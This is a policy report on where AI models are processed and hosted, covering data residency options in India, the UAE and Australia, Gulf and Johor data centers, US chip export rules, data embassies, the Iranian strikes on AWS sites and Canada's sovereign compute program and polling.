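OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026. One of them, Terra, launched on Bedrock on July 13, according to AWS. Indian customers could keep Terra's processing in the country from August 18, 40 days after OpenAI's release, and a bank could easily wait that long. But when AWS introduced the India service, it offered Sol, the most capable of the three, only through worldwide routing.

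OpenAI's own India service has the same limitation, since it offers only Luna. According to its documentation, OpenAI offers data residency for GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra only in the United States and the EU, so an Indian customer could not have OpenAI store those models' output in India or run the models there.

The UAE started further behind. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Enables Inference Residency for UAE Enterprise and Education Users* reported that local processing for ChatGPT supported GPT-5.2 when OpenAI introduced it there in August 2026. GPT-5.6 was already on sale elsewhere. OpenAI has since added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but UAE customers who choose local processing still cannot use image generation, the newer memory feature or ChatGPT Work.

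The order in which countries get local processing depends on the developer and the cloud. Amazon offered it for two Claude models in Japan and Australia in October 2025 (AWS, *Introducing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5*, 2025), well before it did in India. With OpenAI's models, India came first. AWS's *Accessing OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock from Australia with global cross-Region inference* describes only worldwide routing for Australian users of GPT-5.6. The Melbourne hospital, which is not allowed to process national health records abroad, could therefore keep processing in Australia by using Claude on Bedrock or GPT-6 Luna directly from OpenAI, but not by using GPT-5.6 on Bedrock with worldwide routing.

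Providers probably offer small models first because every model needs its own machines. Suppose one copy of a large model fills eight accelerators, and the provider wants two copies in each of two cities in case one fails. It has to set aside 32 accelerators before serving any customers. A small model that fits on one accelerator needs only four. The pooling problem also occurs within each country, because customers who spread their requests over five models create five small pools.

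A customer that insists on local processing may therefore have to choose between a newer small model and an older, larger one. In India, the bank can get GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI or GPT-5.6 Terra from Amazon. To find out which is better at summarizing complaints in Hindi and Marathi, the bank would have to test both on its own files.

### Checking where a request ran

The simplest evidence of where a request was processed is the provider's own record. Amazon's audit log for Bedrock includes the region that ran the model for each request, which should always be Mumbai or Hyderabad under the India setting. Anthropic returns a similar field with every answer, but its only values are the United States and "global". ChatGPT administrators can see their configured region in the workspace settings. This is weaker evidence because it shows what OpenAI has promised, not where a particular conversation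 went.

The bank could have its software check the field on every request and raise an alarm if it shows another region. This would catch the most likely failure, a programmer's mistake with the prefix, but not falsification by the provider, which writes the records. A large cloud company has strong reasons not to falsify them, since it would risk lawsuits and losing its most valuable customers, but a regulator may want better proof.

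Response time provides an independent but weak test of where a request was processed. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A request from Mumbai to Virginia and back covers at least 26,000 kilometers, so it takes at least 130 milliseconds. If the first word of a fresh answer arrives within 100 milliseconds, a machine in Virginia can't have written it. But a large model often needs several hundred milliseconds to begin, which makes it hard to separate travel time from computing time. Singapore is even harder to rule out, because the round trip from Mumbai takes only about 40 milliseconds.

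Looking up the location of the internet address does not help much either, because it shows where the request enters the provider's network, and the provider can forward it from there.

The signed measurements used in confidential computing identify the software and the chip, but not the building the chip is in. An auditor could in principle confirm the location by visiting the Mumbai data center, recording which chips are there and comparing them with the signatures returned with the bank's answers. For most customers, an ordinary audit is more realistic. An independent auditor examines the provider's routing rules, checks a sample of its logs and confirms that the model is installed where the provider claims. The Reserve Bank's outsourcing rules already require the bank to keep a right to audit its provider, so the bank needs to make sure that this right covers the systems that route its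 requests.

Proof of location would not settle every legal question. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* points out that local processing does not automatically make a company's use of AI compliant with Indian law. The bank is still responsible for getting customers' consent, controlling who can open the summaries and deciding how long to keep them.

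## The Gulf and Johor: data centers built for foreign users

Unlike the Mumbai bank, many customers don't have to care which country a model runs in, provided it answers quickly and cheaply, and a few places have built data centers mainly for them. In the UAE, a country of about 11 million people, Abu Dhabi is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, went from almost no data centers to one of Southeast Asia's main clusters in about three years.

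### The Abu Dhabi campus

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus for AI data centers. That is nearly four times the industry's estimate of India's entire cloud capacity in early 2026. The project is led by G42, the AI company of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

The plan is openly meant to serve users abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, and that the computing is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Distance is not much of an obstacle at that range. A signal takes at least 32 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometers and back, a small part of the time a large model often needs to begin its answer.

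Construction started with Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The official announcement, Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), promised "low latency inferencing", so the partners planned for inference from the start. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, were complete by early December 2026. They make up 4% of the planned campus and may not yet have all their chips.

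The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others. Al Kaissi, a G42 executive quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, also spoke of "deep discussions" with American hyperscalers. Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) estimates that the whole campus, if built, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

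Some of the computing will serve the UAE itself. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first gigawatt would be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. The UAE also has its own residency demands, mainly for banks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the country's central bank has launched a "sovereign financial cloud" with Core42, a G42 company, to keep financial firms' systems under closer supervision. But if Ellison is right about the first gigawatt, domestic demand cannot explain the plan to build five.

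### Chips that need Washington's permission

The Gulf states have money, gas and empty land, but they cannot import the best accelerators unless the US government agrees. The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to these chips, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

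The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, each company's chips would use about 70 megawatts, a third of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested publicizing these requirements so that other buyers would know what to expect.

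A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, made access easier for some buyers in the UAE. The table summarizes the rule, based on the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | Can it get advanced AI chips without a license? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes, but state-owned companies and contractors do not share the exemption |
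| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but US officials intend to review its applications favorably |
| Any other company | No, unless US officials add it to the list |

If G42 and Core42 have not "become US companies" by the April deadline, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The law firm note *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean anything from registering a parent company in Delaware to selling control to Americans.

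This is an odd condition to put on a country's national AI company. Core42 runs the central bank's sovereign cloud, and if it were an American company, it would be subject to American court orders for the data it controls there. The UAE would have better access to chips but a weaker claim to sovereignty over the computers that use them.

Critics in Washington think the UAE got the better of the deal. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States received in return. The rule cites the UAE's help in the 2026 war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Neither is a new promise, so the critics have a point. But the deadline gives American officials leverage, and they can change the list at any time.

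### Saudi Arabia

Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity. It says it is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The newspaper also reported in September 2026 that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which would pay for about 80 megawatts at Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt. Humain planned to start small, with up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam.

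The customers are again largely foreign. In November 2025 Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, and Amazon has also agreed to work with Humain. The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain still needs licenses for its chips. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if Washington offers other Gulf states similar terms. Both countries also depend heavily on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026) warns in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi* that trouble at the company could complicate their plans.

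### How Singapore's pause filled Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Existing ones were using about 7% of the country's electricity, and Singapore has little spare land and imports nearly all its fuel. The government began accepting proposals again in 2022 but picked only four in the first round. Together they total about 80 megawatts, less than half the capacity G42 has just finished in Abu Dhabi.

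Companies still wanted more data centers than Singapore would approve, and Johor was the obvious place to build them. Land there is much cheaper than in Singapore, and Malaysia had spare generating capacity. In 2023 the national electricity company promised to connect data centers within about 12 months, instead of three years or more. The main sites are within about 60 kilometers of central Singapore, so a round trip through fiber takes under a millisecond. A company could keep its network connections and most of its engineers in Singapore and put the machines across the border.

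DC Byte, a research firm, counted about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in Johor in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024, though most of the 2024 capacity was under construction or only planned.

Singapore's rules allow companies there to use data centers in Johor. Its privacy law lets a company send personal data abroad if the recipient protects it to a comparable standard, and banks may use foreign data centers if they manage the risks. If Singapore had combined its pause on new data centers with a requirement to process data at home, companies would have had to compete for the city's limited computing capacity. Johor might still have had data centers, but for different customers.

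Many of those customers are Chinese. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, became one of the largest users of Johor's data centers, and some of the biggest sites belong to DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese company GDS. Chinese AI developers can use American chips in Malaysia that they cannot easily get at home. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so they could train models on servers they had rented there.

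American export rules only partly restrict this. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 guidance that exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with a parent in China, even if the chips are going to Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The rule depends on the nationality of the company that receives the chips, so a Malaysian company can receive them and rent them out by the hour. American analysts who study India's spare capacity worry about the same gap.

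Malaysia has since made building harder:

- **Approvals.** Johor set up a committee to vet data centers in 2024. In its first five months it turned down about 30% of applications, partly over water and power use.
- **Power.** New electricity prices in July 2025 were expected to raise large data centers' bills by 10 to 14%.
- **Water.** Johor introduced a higher water price for data centers in 2025 and asked developers to avoid designs that need a lot of it. The state already sells river water to Singapore under an agreement from 1962.
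- **Chips.** Since July 2025 anyone who wants to send advanced American AI chips onward from Malaysia has needed a Malaysian permit.

These measures reflect concerns similar to those that led Singapore to stop. Johor has much more land than Singapore, but a data center for foreign users competes with local households for water just as one for local users would, and the households get less in return.

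### Data embassies

A country that wants its data processed abroad may still want its own law to apply to that data. A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, meant to keep a state's data under that state's law while the data is held in a host country.

Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg. It runs most of its public services online and borders Russia, so it wanted a copy of the state's records that would survive an invasion. The two governments signed a treaty in 2017. The copy includes the population, land and business registers and court files, and it sits in a data center owned by the Luxembourg state.

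The treaty gives the rented space much the same protection as an embassy building. Luxembourg's police, judges and tax officials may not enter it or search the servers without Estonia's permission, and Luxembourg must protect it from intruders. The two governments wrote a separate treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations was written for buildings with diplomats in them, and it was not clear that it would cover an unstaffed server room.

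Luxembourg still controls everything around the room, supplies its power and network, and could withdraw from the treaty. If Luxembourg broke the treaty, Estonia could complain and seek a settlement, but it could not send police there to guard the servers. This matters little between two friendly EU members, but it would matter more between states whose relations might worsen.

Gulf governments are using the idea to attract business. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 under which foreign customers' data in its data centers can stay subject to the law of the customer's country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub.

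| Hub in the Saudi draft | Who uses it | Whose law applies to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own purposes | That government's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | A company that both governments accept as operator | The foreign government's, to the extent the agreement provides |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved cloud provider | That of a foreign country on a Saudi list, whose courts can give the provider orders |

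The private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement, and the agreement between the two governments would settle who may enter. The virtual hub changes the law that applies to the data but does not create a protected building. The draft also lets Saudi Arabia act to protect its own security, and a foreign ministry would want to know exactly when Saudi Arabia could do so before moving anything important there.

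A host country could keep a larger role by having its courts vet any request for access, an arrangement described by EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service. This would guard against questionable police demands, but it would also let the host's judges decide who gets access, which Estonia's treaty was written to avoid. Cooper, whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, also mentions encryption as a way to control who can read which data, and expects the binding agreements to take time.

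Even a perfect agreement would bind only the two states that signed it. If France put a ministry's AI service in a private hub in Riyadh and hired Microsoft to run it, the CLOUD Act would still apply to Microsoft.

No AI service appears to run under data embassy terms yet. France and the UAE agreed in February 2025 to explore "virtual data embassies" for AI and cloud computing. Estonia's data embassy holds records and the systems needed to use them, which ordinary servers can handle. An embassy for AI would also need accelerators, an American license for them in most of the Gulf, and a developer willing to put its model file in a room that the host's police may not enter.

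### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In the first days of March, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and further damage from the water used to fight fires (quoted in Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

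Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, with separate power and networks, all within 100 kilometers of one another. If each zone had a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the zones failed independently, the chance of losing two or more of the three would be about 0.03%. The assumption of independence works for fires and burst pipes but fails in a war, because an attacker who can reach one zone can usually reach the others and has a motive to try.

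In September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline, and data held only there was also lost. Most customers had already recovered in other regions, using backups or copies they made while the data was still accessible.

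Residency rules made that recovery harder. AWS advised its customers to move to other regions, but some could not legally take their data abroad (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). The UAE's central bank had to give banks short-term permission to use foreign data centers (Semafor, 2026, *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes*). Keeping customers' records in the country normally helped the regulator oversee them, but within about a week it had put those records at risk.

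In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location near an air base that hosts American troops. Officials have since been reconsidering the campus. According to The Straits Times, the first phase will probably go ahead with extra protection, and the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

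Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, because the accelerators in a training run constantly exchange results and developers prefer to keep them close together. A dispersed campus would therefore still suit the UAE's plan to serve its neighbors. But the whole country is within range of Iranian missiles, so more sites there would protect less against a long war than a site in another region.

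### What Ukraine moved in 2022

Ukraine faced the same problem and changed its law just in time. The law had required state bodies to keep important data on servers in the country, but on February 17, 2022, parliament voted to let them use foreign clouds. Russia invaded a week later, and one of its early missile strikes hit a government data center, according to an account Microsoft published that June.

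Ukrainian ministries moved a great deal of data abroad within weeks. Amazon brought suitcase-sized storage devices into the country through Poland, and by the end of the year it held more than 10 petabytes of data from Ukrainian ministries, universities and companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its systems abroad in under 45 days. Most of this data went into ordinary commercial clouds, without a treaty like Estonia's. Ukraine accepted that foreign law would apply to the data because the alternative was to leave it where Russia could destroy or capture it.

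Ukraine's example supports a different residency rule, which would allow an encrypted copy in a named foreign country from the start. The owner can keep the key at home or in an embassy, because nobody needs to read a backup until something goes wrong. A regulator could still have daily access to the records through the copy at home.

Such a copy is not enough to keep an AI service running. EnterpriseAM quotes another interviewee, Schneier, who calls data "easy" and thinks protecting and restoring the physical infrastructure is the bigger problem. This is especially true of AI. The Mumbai bank could store years of records on a rack of disks abroad, but if both Indian sites failed, it would also need accelerators and a copy of the model abroad, and permission to process its customers' data there.

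### Building without a local residency rule

Neither the Abu Dhabi campus nor Johor's data centers depended on a law forcing companies to process data there. The cause is clearer in Johor. Singapore limited data center construction but allowed data to leave, so companies built in the nearest place with land and power. In the Gulf, state money and American chip licenses mattered more, and much of the planned capacity may never be built. India's new data centers for foreign customers follow the same pattern, attracted by a tax holiday.

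Both places depend on other countries' residency rules. The UAE can serve half the world's population, as it claims, only if those people's countries let their data go to Abu Dhabi. India is within the 3,200 kilometers, but the Mumbai bank could not safely send its old payment complaints to the UAE, and an Indian phone company could not send its network logs. If more of the UAE's neighbors adopted such rules, the campus could still train models and serve customers with less sensitive data, but it would lose hospitals, banks and ministries. Data embassies are partly an attempt to win back these customers.

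A country that hosts data centers for foreign users also has less control than its share of the world's computers might suggest. The US government decides which companies in the UAE may have the chips, and the main tenants are American companies that could leave, or could face the tax on foreign data centers that Trump threatened in November. Johor's operators depend on customers in Singapore and China whose governments could restrict them. Malaysia and the UAE can tax and regulate the data centers, but they cannot make foreigners keep using them.

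## Canada: public opinion and a national compute program

The Canadian government is paying for computing in Canada so that Canadians depend less on foreign suppliers, whereas the UAE and Johor host data centers mainly for foreign users. Two-thirds of Canadians say it matters that their personal data stays on servers in Canada. About as many would oppose a large AI data center within a few blocks of their home.

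Dependence on the United States is the main worry. Three American companies take about 85% of Canada's cloud spending, according to the bank RBC (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Majority concerned about possible threat from U.S. to Canada’s sovereignty* (2026) reported a Nanos poll in which 64% of respondents were concerned that the United States could threaten Canada's sovereignty and 19% were not.

### What Canadians say about hosting

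*Trends in Internet Use and Attitudes* (2026), a survey for CIRA, the organization that manages Canada's .ca internet addresses, asked 2,000 adult internet users in March and April 2026 how important it was to them "that your personal data be stored on servers located in Canada". It was very important to 38% and somewhat important to another 29%. Another 8% called it unimportant, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. The share who thought it important ranged from 60% in New Brunswick to 70% in Manitoba and in Newfoundland and Labrador, but these differences may be due to chance because each of those provinces had only about 100 respondents.

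That question is about storage and does not mention AI. In May 2026 the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) offered people two statements about AI computing. Of those polled, 46% chose "We need domestic AI infrastructure to ensure digital services stay under Canadian control". Another 25% chose "This is not really a concern in a global technology economy", and 28% could not say. (The institute's charts cover 1,680 adults, though its method note gives 1,803.)

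People may care less about where AI runs than about where companies keep their files. But the question's format could also explain the lower figure, since respondents were asked to pick one of two statements and more than a quarter picked neither.

Support is stronger within organizations than among the public. In a KPMG (2025) poll of businesses, 92% of respondents wanted the government to focus on building more AI computing. Another KPMG poll, reported in The Hill Times' *Public servants urge data sovereignty in recent survey*, found that 94% of public servants wanted citizens' data stored in Canada. KPMG advises companies and governments on such projects, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

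### Whether the demand is growing

No Canadian survey series shows a rise over time, because CIRA first asked its storage question in 2026. An earlier CIRA survey found that 76% of Canadians were concerned about the security and privacy of personal information stored in or routed through the United States, according to iPhone in Canada's *CIRA Releases Snapshot of Canada's Internet Landscape, Online Habits* (2017). An older Ryerson University survey about social media found that 86% supported requirements to keep Canadians' data in the country, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *86% of Canadians support requirements to keep their data in Canada*.

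The surveys asked about a worry (76%), a legal requirement (86%) and a personal priority (67%), so the drop from 86% to 67% does not show that demand fell. People find it easier to support a rule than to say its subject matters to them personally. CIRA would have to repeat its 2026 question for several years to show a trend.

International polling has the same gap. In *Click, Trust, Rule*, Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) surveyed 13,515 internet users in 16 countries about online privacy but did not ask where data should be hosted.

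| Country | Concerned about online privacy, 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 82% | 85% |
| Britain | 77% | 82% |
| France | 70% | 76% |
| Germany | 66% | 70% |

Canada's three-point rise is within the margin of error. Europeans were less worried than Canadians in both years, so general concern about privacy does not explain Europe's stricter rules well. The closest European evidence on dependence is a 2025 survey of companies by the German industry association Bitkom, in which 78% thought Germany relied too heavily on American cloud providers. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public in both Canada and Europe the same question about hosting.

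### Price, quality and ownership

None of these polls asked people what they would give up, so the 67% in CIRA's survey doesn't show how many would accept a higher price or an older model. A better poll would ask whether they would pay C$33 a month instead of C$30 for a chatbot that runs in Canada, since AI companies charge roughly 10% more for regional processing. It could also ask whether they would accept last year's model for C$30.

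People's behavior suggests that many hold this preference weakly. When CIRA asked what they had done in the past year because of privacy concerns, 41% said they had declined an app's permissions, 34% had deleted an app and 5% had switched to a Canadian service. The 5% is an imperfect measure of indifference because many popular services have no good Canadian alternative.

Many Canadians also don't want to pay for AI data centers through their taxes or electricity bills. In a March 2026 Abacus Data poll, 48% opposed government financial incentives to attract the centers and 31% supported them, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Majority of Canadians think AI data centres will raise electricity prices*. In the same poll, 81% said large technology companies should pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure they need. But 56% said Canada needs more AI data centers to stay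 competitive.

The polls of the general public also don't distinguish between Canadian location and Canadian ownership. CIRA's question mentions only location. Angus Reid's statement combines "domestic AI infrastructure" with "Canadian control", so someone who would be happy with a Microsoft data center in Toronto and someone who wants Microsoft out could both agree with it.

Narrower groups have given mixed answers:

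- In KPMG's business poll, 90% wanted incentives for companies such as the hyperscalers to join "sovereign data initiatives" that keep data in Canada. These respondents apparently accept a foreign owner if the data stays.
- In a 2025 CIRA survey of cybersecurity professionals, 82% said a provider's country of origin had become more important and 56% had reconsidered an American option, according to MobileSyrup's *Study*. CIRA sells cybersecurity services itself.
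- When the business news site The Logic asked its subscribers, 38% would include foreign hyperscalers in sovereign AI plans and just over a quarter would not. Its subscribers are not a representative sample.

### A data center nearby

Opposition depends heavily on how close the data center would be. Leger's *AI Data Centres* (2026) asked respondents about their province, Abacus asked about their community, and Angus Reid asked about a site within a few blocks. Reevely and Hemmadi's *Most Canadians are skeptical of AI data centres in their communities* (2026) is the source for the Abacus poll's sample size and dates.

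| Proposed location | Poll | Support | Oppose | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own province | July 2026, 1,505 people | 44% | 42% | 14% unsure |
| Own community | March 2026, 1,931 people | 16% | 34% | 39% "it depends", 11% unsure |
| Within a few blocks | May 2026, 1,680 people | 15% | 68% | 17% unsure |

The polls differed in wording as well as distance. Abacus let people answer that it would depend on the details, and many who did would probably have said no if forced to choose. Just before asking, Leger told respondents that the government planned "a fully Canadian-based AI service" that would need new data centers, which may have raised support.

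In October 2026, Angus Reid asked more than 4,000 people what their provincial governments should do about large data centers. Cairns (2026) reported in *Poll finds 70% in Saskatchewan want limits on large data centre development* that 64% wanted to limit them and 18% wanted to encourage more. This does not prove that opinion had turned against data centers since Leger's July poll, because a person can support some data centers and still want a limit on them.

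Among those who wanted limits, 51% cited water use, 38% cited higher electricity costs and 34% feared that technology companies would get most of the benefit. Among those who wanted more building, 47% cited investment, 33% competitiveness and 30% jobs. Both groups gave ordinary reasons for opposing or supporting an industrial project, and neither group's list includes control of Canadians' data.

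A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026 found that 57% of Americans would oppose a data center in their community and 14% would accept one (BOE Report, 2026). The Abacus poll found 34% of Canadians opposed, but the two polls offered different answer choices, so the lower figure does not show that Canadians are more welcoming.

Hundreds of people marched in Vancouver in May 2026 against proposed AI data centers, after the telecom company Telus announced two in the area. Karadeglija (2026), in *Opposition brewing as data centre capacity is set to explode across Canada*, reports that by July plans for a construction boom were meeting opposition across the country. Enoch (2026), in *Canada’s data centre build-out is bypassing local opposition*, accuses governments of "steamrolling" objectors for the sake of speed. Enoch writes for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank,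 but the polls support his premise that many residents object.

### The federal program

The federal government launched its Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, with up to C$2 billion over five years.

| Part of the strategy | Maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700 million | Helps companies and universities build or expand AI data centers |
| Public supercomputing | C$1 billion | Pays for a new supercomputer and upgrades to existing research computers |
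| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | Helps smaller companies rent computing power |

At Stargate UAE's price of about US$30 billion per gigawatt, the whole C$2 billion would buy roughly 50 megawatts of computing capacity. That could be very useful to researchers and start-ups, but it could not replace the American cloud providers.

The first large award went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. The government promised it up to C$240 million to buy computing in a new data center in Cambridge, Ontario. CoreWeave, an American company, runs the data center.

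The November 2025 budget committed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. Of that, C$800 million came from funds the government had already set aside, so adding the budget figure to the original C$2 billion would overstate the program. All these figures are commitments, and the government pays out much of the money as recipients build or buy. Its announcements do not give a reliable total of what it has spent.

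Later plans reach beyond research computing. In September 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a Canadian sovereign cloud, to be developed through the Major Projects Office. The government then asked companies to propose large "sovereign" data centers. A leaked draft of its national AI strategy, due in June 2026, made "building sovereign AI" one of six pillars. The government wants the data centers to be under Canadian control as well as on Canadian soil, according to CBC News' *Canada wants sovereign AI data centres. What does that actually mean?* (2026).

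### Telecom companies and American clouds

Companies have chosen most of the sites. By June 2026 they had announced projects in Vancouver, Kamloops and Merritt in British Columbia, Olds and Grande Prairie in Alberta, Regina in Saskatchewan, and the Toronto area. Two of Canada's largest telecom groups, Bell and Telus, present themselves as domestic alternatives to the hyperscalers. They already own fiber networks and buildings, and they have long served governments and banks.

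Telus and Bell, both Canadian companies, sell AI computing that runs on chips from American companies. Telus opened what it calls a sovereign AI factory in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025, using Nvidia's chips. Bell started its AI business that year with a small site in Kamloops, where Groq supplied the chips for inference.

Canadian ownership also gives less legal protection than it seems. Bell owns Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the northwestern United States, and Telus does business there too. An American judge could therefore order either company to produce data held in Canada, using the same reasoning as an Ontario court that ordered OVHcloud to produce data held in Europe. The companies would have a better defense if their American subsidiaries had no access to the Canadian machines.

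The American companies have far more money to spend. Microsoft pledged C$7.5 billion over two years for Canadian AI infrastructure, nearly four times the strategy's original five-year budget. It also promised to defend Canada's digital sovereignty, although an executive at Microsoft France had testified that the company could not rule out handing over data under an American order. Amazon has cloud regions in Montreal and Calgary, and Meta announced in July 2026 that it would build its first Canadian AI data center in Alberta.

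These investments keep data in Canada but often leave it within reach of US law. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, looked at who owns software tools used in Canada. Of the 201 tools that offered Canadian data residency, one in three had an American parent company. Across all the tools, two-thirds of the operators were subject to the US CLOUD Act, and 17% of the tools were Canadian-owned.

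### Quebec's transfer assessment

Federal privacy law lets a company send personal data abroad for processing as long as the company remains responsible for it. Quebec is stricter, and since September 2023 an organization there must carry out an assessment before sending personal information outside the province.

Suppose an insurer in Montreal wants a model in Virginia to summarize injury claims. It has to consider:

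1. how sensitive the claims are;
2. what the provider will use them for;
3. which safeguards, including contract terms, will protect them;
4. what law applies in Virginia, including its privacy principles.

The insurer may send the claims only if it concludes that they would be adequately protected, and it must then sign a written agreement that reflects that assessment. Fines for the most serious violations of Quebec's privacy law can reach C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

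The rule applies to any destination outside Quebec, so sending claims to a model in Toronto requires the same assessment. A transfer to Ontario would probably be easier to approve, since the fourth step would not involve a foreign government's powers. Using an Amazon data center in Montreal avoids the transfer assessment if the claims and everyone with access to them stay in Quebec, even though an American company runs the machines. The insurer would still need a general privacy assessment for the new system.

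Quebec's rule therefore encourages local processing without requiring it, and does little about foreign ownership. The proposed federal ban on suppliers exposed to foreign data orders would restrict foreign-owned companies even when they process data in Canada. If the government adopts it in that form, Microsoft and Amazon could lose contracts they built Canadian data centers to win.

### The criticism and the government's reply

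Critics say that public money ends up buying foreign chips and foreign-run services. Their best example is the Cohere award, which subsidizes the use of American chips in an American-run data center. The consultancy Deloitte warns more generally that vague aims could lead governments into expensive projects that "deliver symbolic sovereignty". A report quoted in GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* argues that a billion dollars is tiny compared with the hyperscalers' budgets, and that Canada should manage its dependence and look for leverage because it cannot afford independence.

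In *From Sovereignty to Control*, Zhang (2026) objects to the focus on domestic owners and server locations, and argues that the important question is "who can access systems, under what conditions, and with what constraints". He writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies. He is right that a carelessly run Canadian cloud could be less secure than a well-run American one. But ownership still matters, because access also depends on which courts can give the operator orders.

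The government does not claim that Canada can do without American suppliers. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called digital sovereignty "the most pressing policy and democratic issue of our time", as Policy Options notes, but he has also said that "data isn't gold in Fort Knox", apparently meaning that data is of little use if nobody can work with it. The Compute Access Fund reflects this compromise. It covers up to two-thirds of the cost of computing in Canada and up to half the cost of foreign computing.

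That answer is reasonable for chips, since no Canadian company makes a competitive accelerator and waiting for one would take years. The Cohere money also supports a Canadian developer, whose models could move to another data center if CoreWeave became a problem. The answer is weaker for operators, because Canadian companies can run data centers. The government could have made a Canadian operator a condition of the award, though it might have had to accept a higher price or a later opening.

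Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the federal government's computing, gave The Hill Times a list of six AI models it uses. Three process requests in Canada and three in the United States, though the department said it stores the data in a cloud data center it has certified.

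## What decides where AI data centers are built

Canada's compute program and the EU's proposed cloud law are both based on the assumption that governments can change where AI computing takes place. Evidence from many countries suggests that they can, but that a quick power connection does more to attract data centers than a data residency rule. Residency rules matter mainly for inference on regulated data, and even then only if the country has enough of that work to keep the machines busy.

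### Where AI computing is now

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, and the remaining 18% or so to all other countries. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases these shares on customs and production data. China's share is probably less certain than the US share, because smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's total, by Epoch's median estimate.

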